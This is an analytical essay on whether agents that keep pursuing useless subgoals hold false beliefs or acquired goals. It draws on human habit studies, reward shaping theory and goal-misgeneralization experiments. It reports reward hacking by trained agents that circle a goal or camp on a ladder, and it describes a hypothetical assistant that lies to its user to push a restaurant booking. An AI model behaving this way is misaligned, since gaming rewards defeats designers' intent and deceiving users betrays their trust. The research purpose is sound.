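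Studies of differences between individual rats come closer to showing a new desire. When a cue regularly comes before food, some rats approach the cue and will work to make it appear. Others go to where the food will arrive and show much less interest in the cue. Both kinds of rat have learned that the cue predicts food, so a difference in that belief cannot easily explain why only some are attracted to the cue. A rat that works to make the cue appear is also doing more than reacting to it. But the cue has always led to food, so the rat's interest does not show that it would still want the cue after learning that the food had stopped for good.

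### The search for habits in people

If habit explains why people cling to useless means, enough practice should create such habits. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that it did. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

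de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce the same effect of practice and failed each time. In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent a mild electric shock to the wrist on the same side. A brief group had two practice trials with each signal, and an extended group had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shock device from one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. Anyone who still pressed the pedal for the safe wrist might have formed a habit, but might also have doubted the experimenters, so the students rated afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come. The extra practice did not make the students' habits stronger. The other failures involved a loud noise in place of the shock, a task with rewards, and two attempts to repeat the 2009 study.

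These failures affect how to interpret earlier studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding to avoid a harmless outcome more often than other people did. Many researchers had attributed this to unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think their results better fit the suggestion that these patients have trouble using what they know to guide their actions, in which case the persistence would be a planning error.

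Later attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment also failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two: one by Pool and colleagues at several sites, and one by Gera and colleagues, who scanned participants' brains as the original study had. In both, people cut back on the unwanted snack by a similar amount after one day of training and after three. But when the two teams sorted participants into clusters, most people in both training groups seemed not to have cut back at all. Both teams concluded that a single day of training on the task is enough to create habits.

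Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubted this. The participants knew they didn't have to eat the snacks they won during the test, so even full participants might have wanted to save some for later. Others might have thought that winning more snacks counted as doing well, or they might have been bored. In all these cases the person would be pursuing a goal, and the only mistake would be the experimenter's assumption that the snack had become worthless.

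To make the loss of value harder to miss, the team used money, and after devaluation one of the two outcomes lost the participant money. They trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three days. The extra training again made no difference, and most participants now behaved in a goal-directed way. Participants were more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had worked less well on them or if they had misunderstood the instructions. The team also reanalysed the two snack studies and found that apparent habits there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked. They had planned neither the reanalysis nor the check on misunderstanding in advance, so these results are weaker than the main one. Still, they suggest that many supposed habits came from an ordinary desire for the outcome, and a few from false beliefs about the rules.

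In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which the reward stays the same but the action that used to produce it now prevents it. This test did not reveal habits either.

These results don't show that people lack habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made people's responses feel more automatic to them but did not make people less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. A measurable loss of control may take weeks or months of practice, which few experiments provide. People may also form habits quickly and then override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a task in which participants responded habitually when they had to act very fast but followed their current goals when they had longer to prepare. Such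 a habit is very different from the miser's love of money. If these participants had come to want the old response for its own sake, a little more time would not have made them give it up.

### Points and chocolates

Experiments with points and sweets are closer to the miser's situation, because the participants deliberately collect something. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee, Yu, Zhang and Zhang offered people a choice between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most people preferred vanilla, and most chose the short task. For another group, the researchers added a medium, a token whose only value is what it can buy. The short task now earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the long task earned 100 points, which bought pistachio. More people in this group chose the long task, though most still preferred vanilla.

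These people knew what the points would buy, so they had no false belief about the exchange. They had also learned about the points only minutes earlier, which left little time for the slow association that Mill described. They probably compared 60 with 100 without asking which ice cream they would get. That is a planning error, though someone could equally say that they briefly believed the larger number was the better deal. To show that people wanted points for their own sake, the researchers would have had to find that they worked longer for points that bought nothing.

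In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang, Cai and Zhang studied people who earn more than they can use. For five minutes, participants could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others for every 120. In the next five minutes they could eat their chocolates, but they could not take any home. Those who needed only 20 noises per chocolate earned nearly 11 chocolates on average and ate about 4.

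Participants had given up the music for chocolates that they had to leave on the table, and they knew they couldn't take any home. The researchers call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired instead of until they have enough. As evidence, they found that people did about the same amount of work at either rate of pay, although those on the high rate needed to do far less. Participants were happier when there was a limit on how many chocolates they could earn. Prompting them to think about what they would do with their earnings also reduced the number of extra chocolates they earned.

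The prompt's effect is the best clue that people's mistake was mainly a failure to plan, because the prompt gave them no new facts about the chocolates and only got them to use what they already knew. A similar prompt would do little for Mill's miser, who may think about his money every day. But his attachment grew over many years, so a ten-minute experiment with chocolates was unlikely to reproduce it.

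## Does a learning machine store a subgoal as an estimate or as a goal?

A simple reinforcement learner is easier to inspect than a miser, because its designer wrote the reward function and the agent keeps its value estimates in a table. If it goes after keys, an engineer can check whether keys themselves earn reward or the agent only predicts that reward will follow. Nobody can look inside a miser and check whether money is an end for him or only something he expects to be useful.

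Whether a learning machine stores a subgoal as an estimate or as a goal depends on more than which table the number is in, even in the simplest machines, where the answer seems plain.

### How a key gets its value

Many agents learn their estimates by temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects each forecast by means of the next one. Suppose it is in state s, takes a step, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Before the step it expected a total of V(s). Now it has the reward r in hand and expects V(s′) from here on, which was worth γV(s′) one step earlier because of the discount factor γ. The agent compares this newer forecast with the old one and moves the old one part of the way towards it:

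V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The learning rate α is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

For example, an agent holds a key and stands one step away from a chest. Walking to the chest earns nothing, and opening it earns 10 and ends the run. γ is 0.9, α is 0.1, and all the estimates start at zero. On the first run, walking to the chest doesn't change the estimate for holding the key, because the estimate for standing at the chest is still zero. Opening the chest raises the estimate for standing at the chest from 0 to 1. On the second run, the walk leads to a state with an estimate of 1, so the estimate for holding the key rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. After many runs, the estimate for standing at the chest is close to 10, and the estimate for holding the key is close to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

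The key's estimated value of 9 comes from the chest's estimated value. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another "bootstrapping".

### When the chests have gone

Now the removal firm takes the chest away, and the agent with the key walks into an empty room whose estimate and reward are both zero. Each visit therefore reduces the key's estimate by a tenth, from 9 to 8.1, then to 7.29. After ten visits it is 9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.1, and after 21 it is below 1.

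The key's estimate falls more slowly if the chest is still there but empty, because the agent must also unlearn the chest's estimate of 10. The first time the agent carries a key to the empty chest, the key's estimate does not fall, since the chest's estimate is still 10 when the agent arrives. The agent lowers the chest's estimate to 9 only after opening it. After ten such visits, the key's estimate is still about 6.6.

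The reward function is correct throughout, because it gives no reward for keys. The forecast is wrong, and further experience corrects it, so the leftover worth behaves like an outdated belief. It is an odd belief, though, because the agent can't correct it by being told the facts. Mara stopped collecting as soon as her neighbour told her about the removal, as Hume predicted for a desire that rests on a mistake. The agent has to carry keys into the empty room again and again, and the worth it assigns to them falls by a tenth each time.

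Even that correction stops if learning stops, and developers often fix a system's parameters before they deploy it, which amounts to setting α to zero. The key's estimate then stays at 9 however many empty rooms the agent walks into, and its behavior looks very much like Joel's. But it would be wrong to conclude that the machine has acquired a new terminal goal.

The machine learned the number as a forecast of what the chest would bring, and the forecast is now false. Resuming the training would distinguish a false forecast from a reward for carrying the key. If each walk with a key also earned a reward of 3, the estimate would fall from 12 to 3, and further training would never bring it to zero.

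### Agents that work out the value afresh

A machine can work out the worth of a key when it has to choose, instead of storing it. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, contrasted two ways in which a brain or a machine might value an action. The first, which they call caching, is a "model-free" method that stores a single number for the action, as the agent above does. The second is "model-based". The agent stores what leads to what and how good each outcome is, and when it has to choose, it chains these short predictions together to see where each action ends up.

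Daw and his co-authors give the example of a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a tray for the food. A cache holds one number for pressing and one for going to the tray, and these numbers are "divorced from the outcomes themselves". If the food goes bad, the number for pressing doesn't change until the rat has pressed and eaten again. A model-based rat changes its entry for the food, so the value of pressing falls the next time the rat calculates it. They use this difference to explain why some rats in devaluation experiments stop pressing and others carry on.

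A model-based key collector would store one entry saying that a key leads to an open chest and another saying that opening the chest gives a reward of 10. Once it learned that the chest was gone, it would calculate 0.9 × 0 = 0 and put the key down, as Mara does.

In an agent like this, each kind of error occurs in a different place. A belief error is a wrong entry about what leads to what. A value error is a wrong entry for how good an outcome is, such as an unintended reward for keys. A planning error occurs in the search, for example when the search stops one step short of the chest. A cached value of 9 is a single number, with no separate places for these errors. It came from multiplying 0.9 by 10, but an engineer who had only the 9 could not recover the two factors or tell that there had been two.

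Caching remains useful because a deep search takes a lot of computation, and the errors from skipping branches accumulate with every step. Caching takes little computation but uses experience inefficiently, because new information passes slowly from each estimate to the one before it. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and uses whichever gives the more certain estimate for the action in question.

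In their simulations, the model-based system's estimates were more certain early in training, since each new observation immediately affected its values for every state. After long training, the cache's estimates became more certain for the lever, which is two steps from the food. The model-based estimates remained more certain for the tray, which is only one step away and takes less searching. The researchers cite evidence of this pattern in rats, though they acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is thinner. In many later experiments, long training failed to produce habits. These results cast doubt on the proposal about when each system takes over, but they do not affect the difference between the two ways of computing a value.

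Many game-playing programs combine the two methods by searching some moves ahead and then using a stored estimate for the position they reach. Such a program drops a useless subgoal at once if the search reaches far enough to show that it is useless. For anything beyond the search, the program relies on its stored estimates, even if they are out of date.

### Paying for subgoals

The slow backward spread of value is also why designers are tempted to reward means. If the agent is one step further back, beside a key it has not yet picked up, the estimate for that position does not change on the first two runs and rises by less than 0.01 on the third. A reward of 3 for picking up the key would raise it by 0.3 on the first run. Adding rewards that encourage progress in this way is called "shaping", and it can make learning much faster.

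A bonus for reaching a subgoal can also ruin the result. Suppose that an agent at the key can either open the chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, or walk away and come back, which takes two steps. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every arrival at the key. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, one round trip reduces the chest's value from 10 to 8.1 but adds a bonus worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The agent therefore does better by making the trip before opening the chest, and it faces the same choice when it returns. The best policy under these rewards is to keep coming back forever, which is worth 2.7 / (1 − 0.81), or about 14.2, so the agent never opens the chest.

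The bonus does no harm here if it is below 1.9 / 0.9, or about 2.11. But that threshold depends on the layout of the house. If the agent could leave the key and return in a single step, any bonus above 1 would keep it from the chest.

This has happened with a real learning agent. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues describe the case, the agent received reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without finishing.

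The agent circled because it correctly predicted that riding in circles would earn reward, so the circling did not come from a false prediction. More training would only have made it better at circling. Relative to what its designers wanted, the agent had a value error, which they introduced by rewarding a means to their goal.

### A bonus that cannot change the goal

The agent on the bicycle could profit from a full circle only because riding away from the goal cost it less than riding towards it had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this observation into a general rule for safe bonuses. The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), its "potential", which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the bonus is then

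F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it leaves one. Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best.

The reason is visible if one adds up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

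The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, as long as the potentials are bounded and the potential at the end of a run is zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

In the key example, let the potential be 3 at the key and zero everywhere else. The agent now loses 3 when it leaves the key and gains 2.7 when it returns. The table gives the agent's expected total, starting at the key, under each scheme.

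| What the agent does | No bonus | 3 for each arrival at the key | Potential of 3 at the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the chest at once | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Makes one round trip, then opens it | 8.1 | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| Keeps returning forever | 0 | 14.2 | −3 |

Each figure in the last column is 3 lower than the figure with no bonus, so opening the chest beats returning endlessly by 10 in both columns. With the plain bonus, returning endlessly comes out ahead.

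*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a designer using the plain bonus of 2 would need to know how long a round trip takes, because the bonus is harmless if the trip takes two steps and disastrous if it takes one.

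### A reward that works as a belief

Looking up which table a number is in is too simple a test of whether it is a goal or an estimate. A potential-based bonus is part of the reward function, so it would count as a goal by this test. But *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a short proof that adding the bonus is equivalent to changing the learner's initial Q-values, which are estimates.

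Wiewiora considered agents that keep an estimate, called a Q-value, for every action in every state. They learn by the rule above, with Q-values in place of V, and the forecast for the next state uses the best action available there. He compared a learner that receives the potential-based bonus with one that never receives it but whose starting Q-values are each higher than the first learner's by the potential of the state. If both learners have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step.

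Suppose the first learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each action at the key, and the second starts with an estimate of 3 for each. On one run, both open the chest. The first receives 10 minus a penalty of 3 for leaving the key, so its estimate for opening rises by a tenth of 7, from 0 to 0.7. The second receives the full 10, which is 7 above its estimate, so its estimate rises from 3 to 3.7. On another run, both walk away from the key. The first receives the penalty of 3, and its estimate for walking away falls from 0 to −0.3. The second receives nothing, which is 3 below its estimate, so its estimate falls from 3 to 2.7. Both learners now rate opening the chest 1 higher than walking away.

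The general proof works the same way. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's correction through the bonus and the second learner's through its starting estimates, so the corrections always match. The learners' estimates still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing its options. Wiewiora points out that almost all the policies researchers use choose this way, including the rule of taking the action with the highest estimate.

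So two machines can have different reward functions and still behave identically throughout their training. Their behavior wouldn't support saying that the first machine has keys as a goal and the second only starts with a high estimate of their value, though an engineer who read only the code might say so. The first machine's bonus acts as a prior belief that keys are worth about 3, and experience can override it just as it overrides the second machine's estimate. The plain bonus for each arrival is different, because the machine keeps receiving it, which permanently changes the level at which the estimates settle.

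Whether more experience would remove the number's effect is therefore a better question than where the number is stored. By that standard, a potential-based bonus and the leftover 9 in the empty house both belong with beliefs. The 9 is in effect an estimate that the agent learned in an old task and starts with in a new one.

But washing out can take a very long time. Ng's theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent may still be far from it when training ends. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning as much as badly chosen starting estimates do. In tasks where the agent must find a goal once before it can learn the way there, starting estimates that are too low may make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows much more slowly if the environment is predictable and the estimates start high. An agent that is still pessimistic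 about the right path when training ends has a belief error, even if its designer introduced the pessimism as a reward.

### When it helps to want the means

A lasting reward for a means can help weaker agents, although the discussion so far has treated it as a mistake, which it would be for an agent with unlimited time to learn and plan. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto in 2009, continued with Jonathan Sorg in 2010, on reward functions produced by evolution. These functions often reward instrumental goals as well as terminal ones, because this speeds up learning. Biologists often give a similar explanation of why desires for food and play seem to be hardwired, although both affect genetic fitness only indirectly.

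An agent that can't plan far ahead can do better by its designer's own standard with the wrong goal than with the right one. In a hypothetical set of 100 houses, each has a key by the door, and 90 have a chest one step further on. If an agent looks only one step ahead and earns reward only for opening chests, the key has no value in its calculation. If it decides whether to take each key by tossing a coin, it will open 45 chests on average. If it also earns a reward of 3 for picking up a key, it will take every key and open all 90 chests, twice as many as before, though it will also pick up 10 useless keys.

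A far-sighted agent would gain nothing from the extra reward, because it could already see the chests, and it might even do worse. In the house where the agent can leave the key and come back, the short-sighted agent opens the chest because it gets 10 now for doing so and nothing for walking away, and it cannot see the bonus for returning. The far-sighted agent sees the whole series of bonuses and never opens the chest. So a reward function that makes up for an agent's limits may become harmful once those limits are gone.

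### Policies without a table

The machines discussed so far have a reward function and estimates that someone can read, but a trained policy may contain neither. Some learning algorithms never estimate values. One of the simplest stores a number for each action, called a preference, and raises it whenever the action earns more than the average reward so far. The preferences determine only how often the agent takes each action, and they don't predict reward. Adding 1,000 to all of them would not change the agent's behavior. If such an agent is trained in houses full of chests, it will learn to pick up keys, but no number in it is a forecast about keys or a reward for them.

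Large neural networks raise the same difficulty. The reward function is usually part of the training program rather than the trained network, and developers may discard a separate value network once the policy is trained. The remaining network may contain something that works like a forecast or something that works like a goal, and the update rules do not require it to keep the two separate. If it picks up keys in a house without chests, researchers have to find out why by observing what it does in other houses or by examining what happens inside it.

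## What did trained game-playing agents do when a subgoal stopped being useful?

In 2022, two teams of researchers published experiments in which a trained agent kept pursuing a subgoal after it stopped being useful. The reward functions were correct and gave no reward for the subgoal itself. In this respect the agents differed from the one that rode its bicycle in circles, and from one that Marklund and colleagues describe in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely because a learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Both teams described their agents as pursuing the wrong goal and called the failure goal misgeneralization. But false predictions by the agents could explain much of this behaviour.

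### More keys than chests

The key-collecting experiment appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, who took the idea from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and touching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

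Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests, and each key opens one chest. The agent can open 5 chests, and it needs every key to do so. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, it can still open 5 chests but needs only half the keys. In mazes like this, Langosco's agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and spent the rest of the run doing this while chests stayed closed.

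Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal partly because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests. That explanation is a little odd, because when keys are scarce, an agent that uses every key opens one chest for each key it collects, though it reaches the key first.

An agent that cared only about chests might have behaved much the same if it overestimated how much extra keys would help it open them. In training, each extra key let the agent open another chest, so a forecast of one more chest per key was accurate, and training did little to teach the network to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. In the test, the forecast was wrong for half the keys. The agent was no longer learning, so collecting useless keys could not correct the forecast, as with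 the leftover 9 in the empty house. The network also had no memory. It chose each move from the current image, which showed the keys it was carrying but not how long it had carried them or what it had done earlier in the run.

Even a small error in the forecast could have caused the detours. The team used a discount factor of 0.999 per step. If opening the last chest is worth 1 now, then opening it after a detour of 50 steps is worth 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. An agent with time to spare would accept the detour if it expected the extra key to bring just over 0.05, a twentieth of a chest. The detours are therefore weak evidence of how strongly the agent valued keys.

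The agent's pursuit of the pictures in the corner is harder to explain by a forecast about chests, because the agent already had keys and could have earned reward by walking to a chest. A learned attraction to the sight of a key would explain this behavior, and that attraction could be a goal or merely a habit like those of the overtrained rats. But the network may also have mistaken the pictures for keys it could reach, which would be another false forecast.

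### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves around a 14 by 14 grid, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point. Colliding with a monster loses the agent 1 point unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns nothing, so shields are useful only for protection. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

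The team trained some agents on runs of 25 steps and others on runs of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them on runs of 200. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the remaining eight on 100 runs. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step runs had little experience of a grid without them. In the test runs, the agents often destroyed all the monsters with many steps left.

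The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields, and they ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they no longer sought them out. The 25-step agents failed only partially, since their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

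At every step, each agent's network received the whole grid, including the positions of any monsters. But a shield is useful only against a future collision, so an agent can receive a grid with no monsters and still act as if more will come. It may also have stored a general estimate that carrying shields leads to better results, which was nearly always true in 25 steps.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the short runs contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, because the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. A person watching those runs could have concluded that shields had no value of their own. But training only adjusts the network towards higher scores, and a network that always preferred shields would have scored well.

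The comparison between run lengths shows that the amount of experience agents had of a grid without monsters changed what they did there. It does not show whether the 25-step agents overestimated what shields bring or had learned to like shields. Longer runs would have corrected an overestimate, but they would also have weakened a liking, because agents that went for apples instead would have scored higher.

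### What the researchers meant by a goal

The disagreement between these two explanations is partly about the word "goal". Shah and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is inconsistent with that task and consistent with another. A model counts as capable if its developers could quickly tune it to do the task. An agent that collects shields because it wrongly expects monsters can meet these conditions.

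An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal that it knows is no longer useful. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables when Alice wanted to see her friends. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows she would prefer one, but it persuades her to go to a restaurant and lies to her about what vaccination does. Telling the assistant what Alice wants would not help, because it already knows. The grid experiment does not show that the shield collectors understood that shields had become useless.

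Langosco and colleagues proposed a more mathematical definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was a "device", which reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The agent's behavior meets the definition if the goal explanation makes the path more probable but the agent earns little reward.

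The team tested the method on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. One path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. For an agent that mostly wandered at random after starting from an unfamiliar square, the probability was about 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes directed behaviour from incompetence, as its designers intended. But it has no separate category for an agent that wants the right thing and goes to the wrong place because it expects to find the thing there, so such an agent would also appear to have the wrong goal.

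### Bad news during the run

Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that received evidence of its failure while it was failing. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order moved through the same world, and the agent learned to follow it. Following the partner was useful only for finding the right spheres.

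The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the rewards and penalties it had just received. This behavior looks more like that of Joel, who kept collecting keys after hearing that the chests were gone.

Joel understood what his neighbour told him, but the agent may not have treated the penalties in its input as evidence about its partner. It had learned to follow a partner that was always right, so it had little occasion to learn that a penalty might mean the partner was wrong. If it did not treat the penalties as evidence, it may still have been acting on a false forecast that it had no way to revise.

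An agent that continues to learn can change its behavior when a subgoal stops being useful. In another of the team's grids, the agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees appeared faster when more were standing. At first the agent chopped poorly, so any improvement raised its score. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there for a long time before it learned to spare trees when few were left.

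The agent could recover only because trees could regrow after it had chopped them all down. By the team's formula, the chance of a new tree on any step was about 9 per cent with one tree standing and one in a million with none. When the researchers reduced the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the trees never came back, and the agent could no longer learn from chopping. Continued learning can correct a strategy that has stopped working only while the agent can still experience something better.

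### The actor and the critic

Researchers could examine the forecast more directly in one of Langosco's agents. The team trained its agents with an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than the critic had estimated. During a test, the actor alone controls the agent, but researchers can still read the critic's estimates.

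The agent played CoinRun, a game where it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. Langosco's agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

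Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by these estimates should have stopped there or returned. Instead, the agent went through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

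The researchers conclude that the critic and the actor had learned different goals: the critic favoured the wall, and the actor favoured movement to the right. But "goal" seems the wrong word for what the critic learned. During training, an agent just to the left of the wall was about to collect 10 points, so a high value estimate there was a correct forecast. In the test, the coin was usually somewhere else, so the forecast was false, which is a belief error to the extent that a value estimate can be a belief.

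If either the actor or the critic has a goal, in the sense of a disposition to bring something about, it is the actor. The actor's behaviour beyond the wall cannot come from the critic's false forecast, because following that forecast would keep the agent at the wall. This counts against the simplest false-belief explanation, that the agent goes wherever its stored estimate is highest.

The actor may not have had a goal of being on the right. Neither the actor nor the critic had ever encountered the space behind the wall, and the actor may have learned little more than to keep moving right while avoiding obstacles. That rule includes no prediction about what lies to the right, and calling it a goal adds little to a description of the agent's behavior. The actor and the critic also share most of their network, so the actor could be using information that does not show in the critic's final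 estimate.

Langosco and colleagues made this comparison only in CoinRun, but it would be at least as informative in the maze of keys. If the critic's estimate rose each time the agent picked up a surplus key, that false forecast might explain the agent's behaviour. If the critic correctly assigned no value to surplus keys while the actor kept fetching them, that explanation would be much weaker.

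### The same keys, with a number for the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisited the keys, adding a model of the wrong goal, or proxy, and a possible remedy. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the maze so that typical training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A run ended once the agent had opened as many chests as the keys and chests allowed. Under the true goal, each opened chest earns a reward of 1. Under the proxy, each key earns 1 − η and each opened chest earns η, where η is between 0 and 1. The proxy approaches the true goal as η approaches 1.

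With η at 0.5, and ignoring the discount for delay, the totals are as follows.

| Maze | What the agent does | Total under the true goal | Total under the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Takes 3 keys and opens 3 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Takes 3 keys and opens 3 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Takes 10 keys and opens 3 chests | 3 | 6.5 |

In the first maze, the two totals are equal for any η, because 3(1 − η) + 3η = 3. With surplus keys, the totals differ, and detours to collect the extra keys reduce the return under the true goal because of the discount.

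This proxy is a model of what an agent trained on chests alone might come to pursue, and the researchers never trained an agent on it. Because the value of keys is written into the model's reward function, the mistake is a value error by assumption. But an agent that falsely expected each surplus key to bring half a chest's reward would take the same detours.

The mathematics of the remedy applies to both explanations because it depends only on how much true reward a policy collects. Ordinary training is meant to maximize average reward over the training mazes, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, pursuing the proxy lowers the reward in one maze in 1,000, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other 999 mazes and loses at most 1 in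 the remaining one. Its average is at most 0.001 below the best, so training may stop with this policy. If pursuing the proxy lowers the reward in nearly all the mazes the agent meets later, it may lose most of its reward.

Minimax-regret training looks at the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected total reward under the true goal, and the first term is the most any policy could earn in that maze. An adversary, a program that selects training mazes, searches for those with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that regret small. If the agent above could lose 0.5 in the one rare maze, its average shortfall would be only 0.0005, but its maximum regret would be at least 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, when the agent can see the whole maze, a policy within 0.01 of the lowest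 possible maximum regret is also within 0.01 of the best average on any mix of mazes from the same set.

Their experiments came close to this ideal only under favourable conditions. Ordinary training in Keys and Chests did not produce the intended behaviour until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had surplus keys, but in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had greatly improved the agent's behaviour by moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels. The most flexible adversary, which also edited mazes to make new ones, did well at every nonzero proportion the team tried, down to one maze in 100,000. But to measure regret, it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests.

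Real tasks seldom come with such a program. A more practical method estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent average score in a maze from its highest score there. With this estimate, training with the same adversary worked less well in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Chests are rare in mazes with surplus keys, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high score there by luck. Its highest score therefore underestimated the best possible score, and its regret looked small in the mazes where it was doing badly.

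The adversary also needs to be able to find or create mazes with surplus keys. If training contained none, the method could still work if the adversary's edits could add them. Designers therefore have to be able to produce situations where the subgoal is useless and give the right rewards there, but they do not have to know whether the agent overestimates how useful keys are or has come to want them.

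### Experiments from 2026

Retraining an agent on a new goal does not necessarily remove the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps to find a different object. Finally, they tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects of a pair in a maze and recording which one each agent reached first.

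The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference between scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs. Agents trained in two stages still favoured features of their first goal, even when their second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned to value the new shape less.

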